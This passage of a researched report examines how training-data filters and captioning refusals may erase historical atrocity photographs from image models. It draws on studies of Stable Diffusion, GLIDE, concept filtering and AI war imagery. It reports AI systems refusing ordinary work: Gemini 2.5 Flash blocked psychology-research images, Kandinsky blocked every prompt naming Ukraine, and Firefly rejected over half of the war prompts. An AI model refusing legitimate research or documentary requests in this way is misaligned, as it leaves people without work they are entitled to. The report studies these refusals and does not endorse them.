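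The audit covered everyday pictures and none from wars or archives. If the classifier makes the same errors on those, a filter meant for pornography would remove some photographs of fully clothed women in refugee columns or prison yards. The thresholds of 0.45 and 0.2 that others have used with LAION's score are stricter than 0.7, so they would flag at least as many photographs. The classifier may still be in use. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a documentation page for its data-preparation software, describes what appears to be the same classifier as a tool for filtering image datasets.

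### How a small error rate removes millions of images

Violent images are rare in a large web collection, so even a low rate of false positives means that many non-violent images are flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 100 million images, of which 100,000 are violent. The filter catches 99 percent of the violent images and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | In the collection | Removed | Kept |
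|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Not violent | 99,900,000 | 4,995,000 | 94,905,000 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 5,094,000 | 94,906,000 |

The filter removes about 5.1 million images, of which only 99,000, or 1.9 percent, are violent. The rest are false positives. The filter removes 99 percent of violent images and only 5 percent of nonviolent ones, but the dataset contains far more nonviolent images.

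DALL-E 2's filters showed a similar pattern, removing 5 percent of the images, most of them harmless. OpenAI didn't publish a false-positive rate or say how many violent images the dataset contained, so the true share of violent images among those removed could be well above 2 percent.

A filter can remove nearly all the images of one subject while removing only a small share of the whole collection. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 violent images are photographs of historical atrocities, and that the filter catches them at the same rate as the rest. It removes 1,980 of them, or 99 percent, and leaves 20, although the collection as a whole shrinks by only 5 percent.

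A filter with fewer false positives would still remove most of these photographs. If the developer cuts the false-positive rate from 5 to 0.5 percent, the filter removes about 600,000 images instead of 5.1 million, but it still leaves only 20 of the 2,000 atrocity photographs. The images recovered are harmless ones, perhaps including many of soldiers, flags and museum cases. To keep the atrocity photographs, the developer would have to change what the filter counts as unwanted or make an exception for them.

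The assumption that the filter catches old photographs as reliably as new ones may be wrong, and nobody seems to have tested it. If the developer trained the filter mainly on recent colour images, it might miss a blurred black-and-white picture of a mass grave, and more than 20 photographs would then remain in the training data.

### Filters for beauty and for matching captions

A quality filter can still remove a photograph that passes every safety filter. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, the model used to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, scores each picture on how attractive it is. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York for *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). Only 15 of the 6,685 images from the museum's photography department scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high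 quality.

Photographs reached 6.5 more often than the museum's images overall, so the low number does not point to a particular penalty on old photographs. The 15 that reached it are 0.22 percent of their department, compared with 0.07 percent of all the museum's images. Photographs had a median score of 5.40, the second highest of the 19 departments, so at least half of them would pass the threshold of 4.5 that LAION used for the largest version of its aesthetic dataset. How many photographs a developer loses depends mainly on how strict the threshold is.

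The museum's photographs are also a more favourable sample than press pictures would be, because curators chose them for an art collection. The predictor appears to score some subjects higher than others. Among paintings on WikiArt, 539 of 4,602 cityscapes scored 6.5 or higher, but only 3 of 1,923 nudes did.

Taylor and colleagues also studied captions in LAION's aesthetic dataset, which has about 1.2 billion images with English captions. They compared how often each word on a list appeared in the captions of images scoring 6.5 or more with how often it would appear there by chance. Words for women appeared more often than chance. Words for men, Jews and Muslims appeared less often, so the filter removed a larger share of those images. The comparison does not explain why, and a caption that mentions Jews may belong to a wedding photograph or a book cover. But many photographs of the Holocaust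 have such captions, and a developer who keeps only the top-scoring images may lose a larger share of them than of other pictures.

The CLIP filter, which removes pairs whose image and caption do not match well, has its own biases. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for choosing training data. DataComp's developers had already removed images that an NSFW filter flagged. The CLIP filter then kept the 30 percent of pairs whose images and captions matched best.

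In a sample of 100,000 image-caption pairs, 48 percent of those with English captions passed filtering, the highest rate of any common language. Western European languages generally had the next highest rates. Among the popular news sites that Hong and colleagues compared, American and British ones had much higher pass rates than those from other countries. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website. A photograph of the Nanjing massacre with a Chinese caption on a Chinese website therefore probably has a lower chance of passing than the same photograph on an American news site.

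Images at newer web addresses also passed somewhat more often than those at older ones. However, the researchers could date only 22.7 percent of the addresses they looked up, and a web address can be much newer than the photograph it leads to. The result is therefore weak evidence about historical photographs, which the study did not test separately.

### When a captioning model refuses

Some developers replace web captions with new ones from a vision-language model, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. If that model refuses to caption a picture, the developer may drop it. This could remove graphic photographs from a dataset even if nobody decided to filter for violence.

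In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to predict the emotions that 1,676 images would cause in people. The images came from three collections used in psychology research, and many are meant to be upsetting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 of them (5.3 percent), including pictures of corpses, accident victims and a bloodied child, as well as sexual images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all of them sexual or showing nudity.

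Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, blocked none of the images. The problem may be shrinking, but a dataset captioned with an older model would keep its gaps until someone captioned the missing images.

It is not known whether refusals have removed historical photographs from any training set. Nowicki and colleagues asked for emotions, not captions, and requests for a plain description might be refused less often, or more often. A developer could also keep the original web caption, or run an open-weight model on its own computers without a company's filter.

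### How to count the missing scenes

No published study appears to have counted how many photographs of historical atrocities a training filter removed, but the tests on art, everyday photographs and museum collections suggest that some losses are likely.

A developer could estimate the losses by counting words in captions before and after filtering. OpenAI did this for a handful of words, including "parent", "woman" and "kid", and found that its filters had reduced the frequency of some much more than others. Counting them across hundreds of millions of captions took a few minutes. For historical violence, the list of words would need to include names of events and places, such as "Bergen-Belsen", "My Lai" and "Srebrenica", in several languages.

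The useful figure is how well a term survives compared with the dataset as a whole:

relative survival = (captions with the term after filtering ÷ captions with the term before) ÷ (all captions after ÷ all captions before)

A value of 1 means the filter removed these images at the average rate. Suppose "Bergen-Belsen" appears in 4,000 captions before filtering and 1,000 after, while the whole dataset keeps 95 percent of its images. The relative survival is 0.25 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.26. The developer could compare this with the figure for Celle, a nearby town. If captions with "Celle" survive at the normal rate, the loss probably comes from what pictures of the camp show, not from German place names or websites. Repeating the count after each filter would separate the effect of a violence filter from that of a filter for beauty or image size.

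A word count alone could still mislead. The 1,000 remaining captions might all belong to pictures of the present-day memorial. The filter would then have removed every photograph of the camp in 1945, and the figure of 0.26 would greatly overstate how much survived. Someone would have to check a sample of the images from before and after filtering. Famous photographs also appear on many websites, so a thousand lost captions might belong to copies of a few pictures. Software that groups near-identical images could help identify these copies. The count would also miss photographs whose captions are only file names.

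For most commercial models, only the developer has both the filtered and unfiltered data. To study a sexual-content filter, outside researchers could start with the two versions of Re-LAION-5B, because the "research-safe" version leaves out about 111 million more image-text pairs than the "research" version. Counting the captions that name camps in each version would show whether a filter aimed at pornography had removed an unusual share of the images with those captions. Doing the same for a violence filter would take more work, because researchers would first have to download the images and run a classifier such as Q16 on them.

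## What a model loses when a subject is removed from its data

Nobody appears to have trained the same image generator with and without violent photographs and compared what the two versions could depict. Four experiments come close. Three, from 2021 to 2024, are mostly of historical interest because they used models that are now out of date and had no matching unfiltered model. The fourth, from December 2025, compared matching models, but its filter removed images of children rather than violence.

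### Three early experiments

The public version of GLIDE, from 2021, shows the most complete loss. Its developers removed images of people from its training data, and testers could not get it to draw a recognizable person.

The model also did worse on subjects that no filter had targeted. Nichol and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size that they trained with the same settings on the data used for the larger GLIDE model. The filtered model drew less faithful pictures for "recycling symbol" and "orange triangle". It was also much worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator.

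Nichol and colleagues thought the filtered model drew symbols less well because its dataset was smaller. That may be right, but the two datasets came from different collections with little overlap, so the source of the images could also explain the difference. The hate-symbol filter may also have contributed by removing some harmless emblems along with swastikas and Confederate flags.

Some of the lost ability came back when they connected the filtered model to CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on unfiltered data. In this method, called CLIP guidance, a program adjusts the picture at every step so that CLIP rates it as a better match for the caption:

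adjusted prediction = *μ* + *s* · Σ · ∇(f(*x*) · g(*c*))

Here *μ* is the generator's own prediction of the next, slightly cleaner picture. f(*x*) and g(*c*) are CLIP's lists of numbers for the current picture and the caption. The gradient, ∇, is the change to the pixels that would most increase the dot product of the two lists. Σ is the variance of the generator's prediction, and *s* sets the strength of the adjustment.

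With help from CLIP, the filtered model produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery. For "a happy person", it drew face-like objects. Pairing CLIP with an ordinary public image generator often gave more recognizable results, so CLIP only partly made up for the missing training images. The filtered model could still fill in erased parts of an existing picture. A user who starts from an archive photograph supplies some of the content that the training data lacked.

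In 2023, Hao and colleagues at Google tested an image model after using automated classifiers to remove as many sexual and violent images as possible from its training data. They gave the model 10,226 prompts, more than half of them written to provoke harmful pictures, and generated four images for each. The 283 prompts that asked for graphic violence produced 1,132 images. A classifier scored these images from 0 to 1, and few scored high.

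Hao and colleagues attribute the low scores to the data filter. This is plausible, but they had no unfiltered model for comparison, and a model trained on everything might have drawn such scenes badly too. If the classifier used for scoring missed the same kinds of violence as the filter, those kinds would have stayed in the training data and gone undetected in the output. A low score is also ambiguous, since a bloodless battlefield and an unrecognizable blur could both get one.

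The same experiment included prompts that named or described hate symbols, such as "swastika", "burning cross" and "iron cross". An automated detector found no hate symbols in the generated images, and people who checked 100 of them found none either. If those 100 were a random sample, about 3 percent of the images could still contain hate symbols.

Hao and colleagues mention filtering only sexual and violent material, so it is odd that the symbols were missing. The violence filter may have removed many pictures that contained them, such as photographs of war. Or the model may have been bad at drawing exact symbols of any kind. Telling which explanation is right would require comparing the model with an unfiltered one.

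In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. They collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images and had each version generate ten images per prompt. A prompt's unsafe score was the share of its ten images that Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged. The average score fell from 0.209 in version 1.5 to 0.144 in 2.1 and 0.113 in XL.

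These averages are weak evidence about violence, because the checker mainly detects sexual content and most of the prompts were sexual. Even for sexual images, the filter may not explain the whole decline, because the versions also differ in their training images and in the part that processes the prompt, and XL's image network has about three times as many parameters as the others'.

Thirty of the study's prompts covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. Two of the researchers looked at the resulting pictures and found fewer sexual images in the later versions, but similar levels of the other four categories. For example, all three versions drew the broken body that one prompt asked for, and the pictures differed only in quality and style. This is the judgement of two people on 900 pictures, but it is what one would expect if version 2.1's filter removed nudity and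 left violence in.

The filter did not fully remove nudity either. Version 2.1 still drew nude figures for some prompts that contained no sexual words but named a painter known for nudes. Similarly, if a violence filter missed Goya's paintings and prints of executions, his name could still lead a model to draw an execution.

### Training the same model twice

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested a proposal to keep image models from producing abuse imagery by removing all images of children from their training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested with a harmless subject, a child wearing glasses, instead of abuse imagery.

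The researchers used two public collections of captioned images, CC3M and LAION-Face. LAION-Face contains only images in which software had detected a human face. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on the images left after filtering. The two models had the same design, initial parameters, data order and random noise, so differences between them should come from the filter.

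To choose the filter, Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of detecting children. The best caught 93.9 percent of the children in a sample of CC3M pictures that show people, but it wrongly flagged 35 percent of the sample's pictures without children. On LAION-Face, it caught 87.3 percent of the children.

More than 1,100 people then rated the generated images. An attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. If a share *r* of attempts succeeds, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

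1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues calculated the smallest *n* that brings this chance to 95 percent. The table includes that number for the filtered models.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Images of children left (estimate) | at least 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of the test subject | 12 | 9 |
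| Change in raters' confidence that a "playground" picture shows one (7-point scale) | −0.35, not significant | −2.28 |
| Change in the apparent age of women drawn for "mother" | +12.5 years | +8.8 years |

Filtered models needed up to about 10 more attempts than unfiltered ones, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from the German research centre CISPA. Needing 12 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 22 percent, so filtering reduced the models' ability but did not eliminate it.

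Even in the pictures that counted as successes, raters judged the children to be at least six years older than those drawn by the unfiltered models. A yes-or-no test of whether the model can draw a child would not have shown this difference.

Creţu and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 images of children, which restored most of the ability. The fine-tuned models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, and the difference in age shrank to about three years.

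All of these models were small by current standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to have less effect on larger models, because a filter misses more examples in a bigger dataset and better models combine subjects more easily. The experiment is strong evidence that an imperfect filter weakens an ability without removing it, but weaker evidence of how much filtering violence would weaken a commercial model's ability to depict it, because pictures of children are far more common than pictures of massacres.

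### Losses in related subjects

A filter removes whole images, so the model also loses everything else they show. To measure this, Creţu and colleagues gave the models the one-word prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman", 50 times each.

For "playground", the filtered LAION-Face model often drew no playground, while the filtered CC3M model did not do significantly worse than the unfiltered one. Creţu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the two datasets contain. Every LAION-Face image contains a face, and the people on a playground are usually children, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of the CC3M images show no people, so many empty playgrounds could remain.

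For "mother", the filtered models drew older women. Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often drew a mother with a baby, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The filter had presumably removed many pictures of young mothers because the mothers were holding their children, and left more of women whose children had grown up.

After CC3M was filtered, raters were more confident that the model's pictures for "mother" showed an adult woman. Creţu and colleagues suggest that the concept became easier to learn once fewer of its training pictures included children. Measured by raters' confidence, filtering improved the model, but its pictures for "mother" no longer showed the relationship between mother and child.

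When the researchers repeated the test with filters that wrongly removed fewer images, the women that the LAION-Face model drew for "mother" were no longer significantly older. The CC3M model still drew older women, however, and its playgrounds became significantly worse. A more precise filter therefore doesn't reliably prevent such losses.

A general quality score would not reveal most of these changes. Creţu and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, and the scores differed significantly in only two of eight comparisons.

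A violence filter would probably affect subjects that often appear beside the dead and wounded. If a share *c* of an object's pictures contain violence and the filter catches a share *d* of those, roughly 1 − *c* × *d* of the object's pictures remain, ignoring false positives. For example, if 80 percent of stretcher photographs show a badly wounded person and the filter catches 90 percent of those, only 28 percent of the stretcher photographs remain. If 10 percent of helmet photographs show violence, 91 percent remain at the same catch rate.

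Filtering would also change the mix of pictures that remain. In this example, the share of stretchers shown without a badly wounded person rises from 20 percent to about 71 percent. A model trained on these pictures could learn to draw a stretcher well but still tend to leave out the patient.

### What the filter leaves behind

The simplest reason a filtered model can still draw a subject is that the filter missed some images. In CC3M, at least 9,800 pictures of children remained, about 0.6 percent of the filtered collection. In LAION-Face, about half a million remained, or 2 percent.

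*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that a model needs 200 to 600 training images of a person's face or in an artist's style before it can imitate them. The estimates cover three models trained on two datasets.

In the earlier illustration of a violence filter, 1,000 violent images remained, including 20 photographs of historical atrocities. The total is above the estimated range but the number of atrocity photographs is far below it, so the same filter, with the same recall, could leave a model able to draw some kind of violence but not a historical atrocity.

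This comparison is rough because the study measured faces and styles, not events. Pictures of one face have a lot in common, while photographs of one massacre may show different people and places from different angles, so a model might need more of them to learn the event. A model trained on many copies of one famous photograph may also learn to reproduce it without learning anything else about the event.

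The missed images are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Creţu and colleagues point out that a filter can remove some parts of a subject more often than others, and that the resulting bias persists however large the dataset is. This may be why the children looked older. A detector is more likely to mistake a 17-year-old for an adult than to make the same mistake with a toddler, so teenagers would make up a larger share of the children left in the data.

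A violence filter would probably catch a sharp, bloody close-up more reliably than a distant shot of bodies in poor light. The remaining photographs could therefore be milder or less clear than the original set, and so could the pictures the model learned to make from them.

### Combining what remains

A model can also draw a removed subject by combining subjects it has learned, which is called composition. The test with glasses depended partly on this, because the filter had removed most images of children but not those of glasses. A model that has learned to draw soldiers, smoke and mud can probably combine them into a battlefield, even if the filter removed every photograph of a battle.

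A model combines concepts badly if it has learned even one of them poorly. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa and Lubana (2023) trained diffusion models on a simple artificial task to control which combinations appeared in the training data. The models' success at a new combination depended on the product of their success at each part. They needed considerably more training to produce combinations of rarer parts.

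As a hypothetical example, suppose a model draws soldiers, smoke and a ruined field correctly 95 percent of the time each. If the successes are independent, it gets all three right in about 86 percent of its pictures (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If the user also asks for corpses, which the model draws correctly only 30 percent of the time because a filter removed most examples, the rate for the whole scene falls to about 26 percent.

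For a particular massacre, the picture might also need the right road, clothing and arrangement of the bodies. If the model gets each of these right 30 percent of the time, its success rate falls to about 0.7 percent. Under the formula Creţu and colleagues used, a user would need 11 attempts for a 95 percent chance of getting the general scene and about 430 for the specific one.

Real image models are more complicated than an artificial task, and the parts of a picture are not independent. But the example shows why the same filter can make one scene slightly harder to draw and another practically impossible. The model has some ability in both cases, so it is useful to ask how many attempts a user would need.

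More attempts help only if the user can recognize a success. Anyone can see whether a child is wearing glasses, but a user would already need to know what the photographs of a massacre look like to pick out the one accurate picture of it among 430.

### What the text encoder adds

Most image generators use a separate text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers for the image network. Training one is expensive, so developers usually reuse an existing encoder unchanged. Creţu and colleagues did this with CLIP's text encoder, so their filter affected only what the image network learned.

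A text encoder trained on unfiltered data can still link a removed subject to related ones. Suppose no remaining caption contains "massacre". If the encoder represents that word with numbers similar to those for "battle" or "killing", the image network can use what it learned from pictures with those captions. The user then gets a related picture instead of a random one, but it may show two armies fighting rather than the killing of civilians.

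Creţu and colleagues tested whether a model can depict a subject when its training data contains no examples of it. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and Sprigatito, a green catlike Pokémon character that first appeared a few months later. The model could not have learned the character, so the test simulated a perfect filter. The researchers tried the character's name and 20 written descriptions, five times each, and never got a picture of it.

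They then fine-tuned the image network on 200 pictures of the character, after which it could draw Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name may have helped, because it contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat". To check, they repeated the fine-tuning with the name scrambled into "Gtriiaostp". The model learned to draw the character and could place it in a forest, but could not reliably add glasses.

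Fine-tuning the text encoder along with the image network eliminated this problem. The character then wore glasses in 85 of 100 pictures under the scrambled name and 87 under the real one. The encoder can therefore affect how well a model combines a subject with others, even after the image network has learned to draw it.

The text encoder may also help explain why GLIDE lost more than the models that Creţu and colleagues trained. Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE's encoder along with the image network instead of using a ready-made one, so the filtered version learned language only from the captions of pictures without people. They also removed pictures of people of all ages, not only children, and their filter had a higher measured recall. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

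### A battlefield and a particular massacre

A filtered model should usually be able to draw some kind of battlefield. The parts of a battlefield appear in many harmless pictures, including photographs of parades, military exercises, re-enactments and ruined buildings. A violence filter will probably also miss some pictures of actual fighting, given how common war is in photographs, films and games. The word "battlefield" doesn't refer to one particular place, so many different pictures count as correct.

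When a model trained on filtered data depicts historical violence, the dead and wounded are most likely to be missing or badly drawn. How much this matters depends on the request. A picture of soldiers advancing through smoke can reasonably depict a battle even if nobody in it is hurt.

There may be few photographs of a particular massacre to begin with, and most of them show the kind of violence the filter is designed to remove. Without those photographs, a model can't reproduce the particular details of the massacre by combining concepts learned from other images.

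The failed attempts to draw Sprigatito are the best available evidence for this. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had learned cats, leaves and cartoon characters, but it could not reproduce the character's appearance from the researchers' written description. A massacre may be even harder to describe, because a user would have to know and write down many details.

The comparison may be too pessimistic. Newer models follow long descriptions much better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did, so describing a photograph in detail might now produce something close to it. Sprigatito also has a fixed design, so a picture with the wrong face fails to depict it, whereas a picture of a massacre could get some details wrong and still convey what happened.

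Fine-tuning could restore a model's ability to depict a particular massacre, as it did for the character, but only if someone has enough suitable photographs. For a well-documented event such as the liberation of Bergen-Belsen, a few hundred should be easy to find in archives. But the best-known photographs of the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, came from one army photographer, Ronald Haeberle, who took only a few dozen.

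Few people photographed events like the My Lai massacre, so even a model trained on unfiltered data may have had too few different photographs to learn to draw the scene accurately. If a model fails to draw such an event, the cause may be a filter or the shortage of photographs.

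## What image models draw in place of historical violence

When people ask image generators for pictures of war, they often get ruined buildings, stoic soldiers or quiet streets, with no dead or wounded. A violence filter on the training data could cause this, but so could a shortage of photographs, training that favours attractive images, or software that rewrites the user's prompt. Most studies of these pictures describe what is missing but can't identify the cause.

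### Ruins seen from above

The most systematic test on a real war is *Generic visuality of war?* by Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025). They compared Midjourney, an American image generator, with Kandinsky, developed by the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber. They collected the images in the first two weeks of March 2024, so newer versions may behave differently.

Every prompt followed one pattern, such as "Generate a professional photo of the city of Avdiivka under attack by Russia". The researchers varied three parts of it:

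- The place was one of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns. The list ranged from places that the Russian army had destroyed and occupied to places that the war had hardly affected.
- The city was under attack, occupied or liberated.
- The party responsible was Russia or NATO. NATO has not attacked, occupied or liberated any Ukrainian city, so these prompts tested whether the models would illustrate invented events.

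The researchers had planned to include Ukraine as a third party, but Kandinsky rejected prompts containing the word "Ukraine". That left 246 combinations for each model.

Midjourney generated images for every prompt, including those about NATO attacks and about a Russian occupation of Kyiv or Lviv, which never happened. Kandinsky blocked 49 percent of the prompts. It blocked every prompt about a Russian attack but drew some NATO attacks, so its filter was probably not triggered by violence alone. It also blocked some prompts about "liberation" by Russia, even though the Kremlin uses that term itself. Makhortykh and Bareikytė interpret the pattern as inconsistent censorship.

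They then coded the pictures by hand for content, viewpoint and light. Ruins were the most common content for both models, and made up more than 70 percent of the elements they recorded for Kandinsky. The next most common were religious symbols for Kandinsky, usually Orthodox churches, and combat for Midjourney, typically shelling or missile strikes. Living people came third for Midjourney. Neither model drew many people, and dead people appeared only in a few of Kandinsky's pictures of cities under Russian occupation.

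Both models mostly showed the city from above, as if from a drone. Almost all of Kandinsky's pictures had this view, while more than 30 percent of Midjourney's were at street level. Kandinsky's pictures were grey and gloomy, but Midjourney's were often sunny and colourful. Some of Midjourney's also had snow-capped mountains behind cities in southern Ukraine, where there are none.

Midjourney's most misleading pictures were of places such as Mariupol and Popasna under Russian occupation. The Russian army had destroyed both cities, but Midjourney drew them intact and attractive, with Orthodox churches. Midjourney could draw ruins, as it had for other prompts, but the words "occupied by Russia" seem to have steered it towards a stereotype of a Russian city.

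The lack of people is harder to interpret, because a request for "a professional photo of the city" is likely to produce a skyline, and no prompt mentioned victims. The audit shows what the two models drew by default. They might have drawn casualties if asked.

### Soldiers without casualties

In *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025) used broader prompts about the same war. On 29 August 2024 they gave 23 prompts to Midjourney 6.1, Adobe's Firefly Image 3 and a version of Stable Diffusion, and collected 200 images. Some prompts were neutral, such as "Depict a scene from the Russia-Ukraine war". Others took a Russian or Ukrainian point of view, or asked for a book cover or film poster.

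People appeared in 156 of the images, and 103 of those showed soldiers, mostly adult men with conventionally attractive faces. Soldiers and civilians often gazed stoically at the destruction. Only 10.5 percent of the images showed active combat. Death, injury and bloodshed were missing, and so, in most cases, was the suffering of children and refugees.

Firefly rejected more than half of the prompts. When it did produce images, it tended to place people in peaceful settings with no sign of war. For a prompt about the resilience of the Russian people, Firefly drew peaceful civilian scenes, while Midjourney drew destruction.

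Laba and colleagues contrast these images with press photography, which they say often shows the dead and wounded, but a study they cite on this war found dead or wounded people in only 1 to 2 percent of the images on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. A generator that matched that coverage would include only two to four such pictures in 200. Coverage of some other wars was much more graphic. In British newspapers, 23 to 30 percent of photographs of the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon were graphic, although that count includes coffins, covered bodies and mourners. For Ukraine, at least, image models may partly be reproducing what the press chose to show.

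### The look of a period

A picture can also misrepresent the past through its style, its objects or the people in it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, measured all three in 30,000 images. Their prompts had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]" and combined 100 everyday activities, such as farming or listening to music, with five centuries from the 17th to the 21st and five decades of the 20th century. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell each generated ten images per prompt. The benchmark shows what these models add to a historical scene when the prompt gives only an activity and a period. It can't show how they depict violence, because none of the activities was an atrocity.

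To measure style, the researchers trained a classifier to sort images into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings, colour photographs and monochrome photographs. For each model *m* and period *t*, they then calculated how dominant the most common style was:

style dominance(*m*, *t*) = max over styles *s* of P(*s* | *m*, *t*)

Here P is the share of the model's pictures for that period that are in style *s*. For the 17th century, 93 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures looked like engravings, while 88 percent of FLUX.1's looked like paintings. For the 1930s, each model drew between 73 and 79 percent of its pictures in monochrome, although no prompt asked for it. When the researchers told Stable Diffusion XL to draw photorealistic images and avoid monochrome, its most common style for the 1930s became painting.

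The benchmark skips the 1940s, but monochrome was the most common style for both the 1930s and the 1950s. So a model asked for a camp in 1945 would probably draw an image that looks like an archive photograph, even if the scene is wrong.

A language model listed objects that would be out of place in each scene, and three vision-language models checked the pictures for them. The checkers flagged anachronisms in 25 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's images of the 1930s and 20 percent of its images of the 19th century. These rates are approximate, because the automatic method agreed with human judgements only 75 percent of the time. Anachronisms across the three image models included a laptop in the 1930s and headphones in the 18th century.

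The demographic results are the weakest part of the benchmark. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used a face classifier to label the gender and race of the people in the pictures, then compared the results with GPT-4o's estimates of what would be plausible for each activity and period. By that standard, FLUX.1 drew too many men, even in cooking scenes, and all three models generally drew too many white people. The researchers call the estimates coarse and say they can't replace historical records.

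### AI-made pictures of the Holocaust

Some image generators do draw suffering. *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop" rewriting history* (CBS News, 2026) carried a report by the news agency AFP on a wave of AI-made Holocaust pictures. One showed an emaciated, apparently blind man standing in the snow at Flossenbürg, a concentration camp in Bavaria. According to the Taipei Times version of the report, the picture seems real at first.

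At least one system could therefore depict starvation and return the image. Neither version of the report names the system or gives the prompt. The person who made the picture may have used an ordinary commercial product or a fine-tuned open-weight model, or may have started from an archive photograph.

Other pictures leave out the starvation. *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025) describes a Facebook image captioned "liberation of the Auschwitz camp" in which the prisoners are well fed and well clothed. *'Incredibly offensive': Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), an AFP report published by CP24, describes a TikTok video of life as a prisoner in Auschwitz that showed rosy faces and comfortable bunk beds and had more than 74,000 likes. Sofia Thornblad, chief curator of a museum of Jewish art in Tulsa, called the video "fantasy-land Auschwitz".

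Image models may sometimes draw healthy-looking prisoners because the user wanted them, not because the model failed. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, told AFP that some people use such images to suggest that conditions in the camps "weren't really that bad".

Pictures on social media are also a poor sample of what image models can draw. Company filters block some pictures, and people post the ones they expect to attract attention. In 2024, Richardson-Walden wrote in *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education* that the filters of commercial image generators made Holocaust pictures somewhat difficult to produce, though users could easily get around some filters. She worried that the Holocaust could fade from public awareness if everyday AI systems made it invisible.

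Historians and memorial sites object mainly to the fabrication, whether or not the picture shows suffering. One widely shared image shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, supposedly Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. CP24 reports that a girl of that name or a similar one lived in western Germany and died in a different camp, Sobibor. Keating and Gkogkou's *AI images of Holocaust violin players circulate online* examines pictures of "Henek", an invented violinist in a camp orchestra. Such orchestras did exist, which makes the story more believable. JNS's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims* quotes the museum as saying that inventing faces for victims risks "turning tragedy into aestheticized fiction".

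In January 2026, memorial sites including Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau signed an open letter, available from the Arolsen Archives as *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*. Its examples of false scenes include invented reunions between prisoners and liberators, and crying children behind barbed wire. The signatories write that some accounts post such pictures for advertising money and others to blur who the victims and perpetrators were. They also fear that viewers will begin to doubt authentic documents. They want platforms to label all AI-made content, remove unlabelled content, and stop paying accounts that distort history. A model that drew starvation more accurately would not resolve these objections, and it could make viewers more likely to doubt authentic documents.

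In Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues' *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (2026), a collection of essays by scholars and museum staff, the historian Jana Keck writes that image models repeatedly draw women in Holocaust scenes as implausibly young, slim and conventionally attractive. Her observation isn't based on a count of images, but it resembles what Laba and colleagues found for soldiers.

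No study from 2026 seems to have systematically tested current image generators by giving them a list of named atrocities and comparing the results with photographs. The nearest equivalent, *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), tested chatbots that produce text. It put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots in three languages, using versions from September 2023. Even the best combinations of chatbot and language gave accurate answers only about half the time. Answers about Babyn Yar, where about 33,000 Jews were killed in September 1941, were usually accurate, but answers about less well-known massacres were worse. Image models may also do better on famous events, but this study can't establish that.

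### Four possible causes

None of these studies compares models trained with and without a violence filter. Makhortykh and Bareikytė write that Midjourney was trained on LAION-5B, whose developers left violent images in, but Midjourney could have filtered the dataset before using it.

**Scarce data.** The photographs may never have been in the collection. In the volume by Lee and colleagues, Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress writes that major libraries have typically put less than 10 percent of their collections online, and archives and museums even less. Computer Weekly reports that Richardson-Walden's research group has similarly warned that mainstream AI models lack "good data" about the Holocaust. Scarcity is a better explanation for little-photographed massacres such as My Lai than for the liberation of the large camps.

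**Tuning towards attractive images.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a picture. Training adjusts the image model to produce more pictures that score well. Unlike choosing the training images with an aesthetic predictor, this happens after the model has already learned from the less attractive ones.

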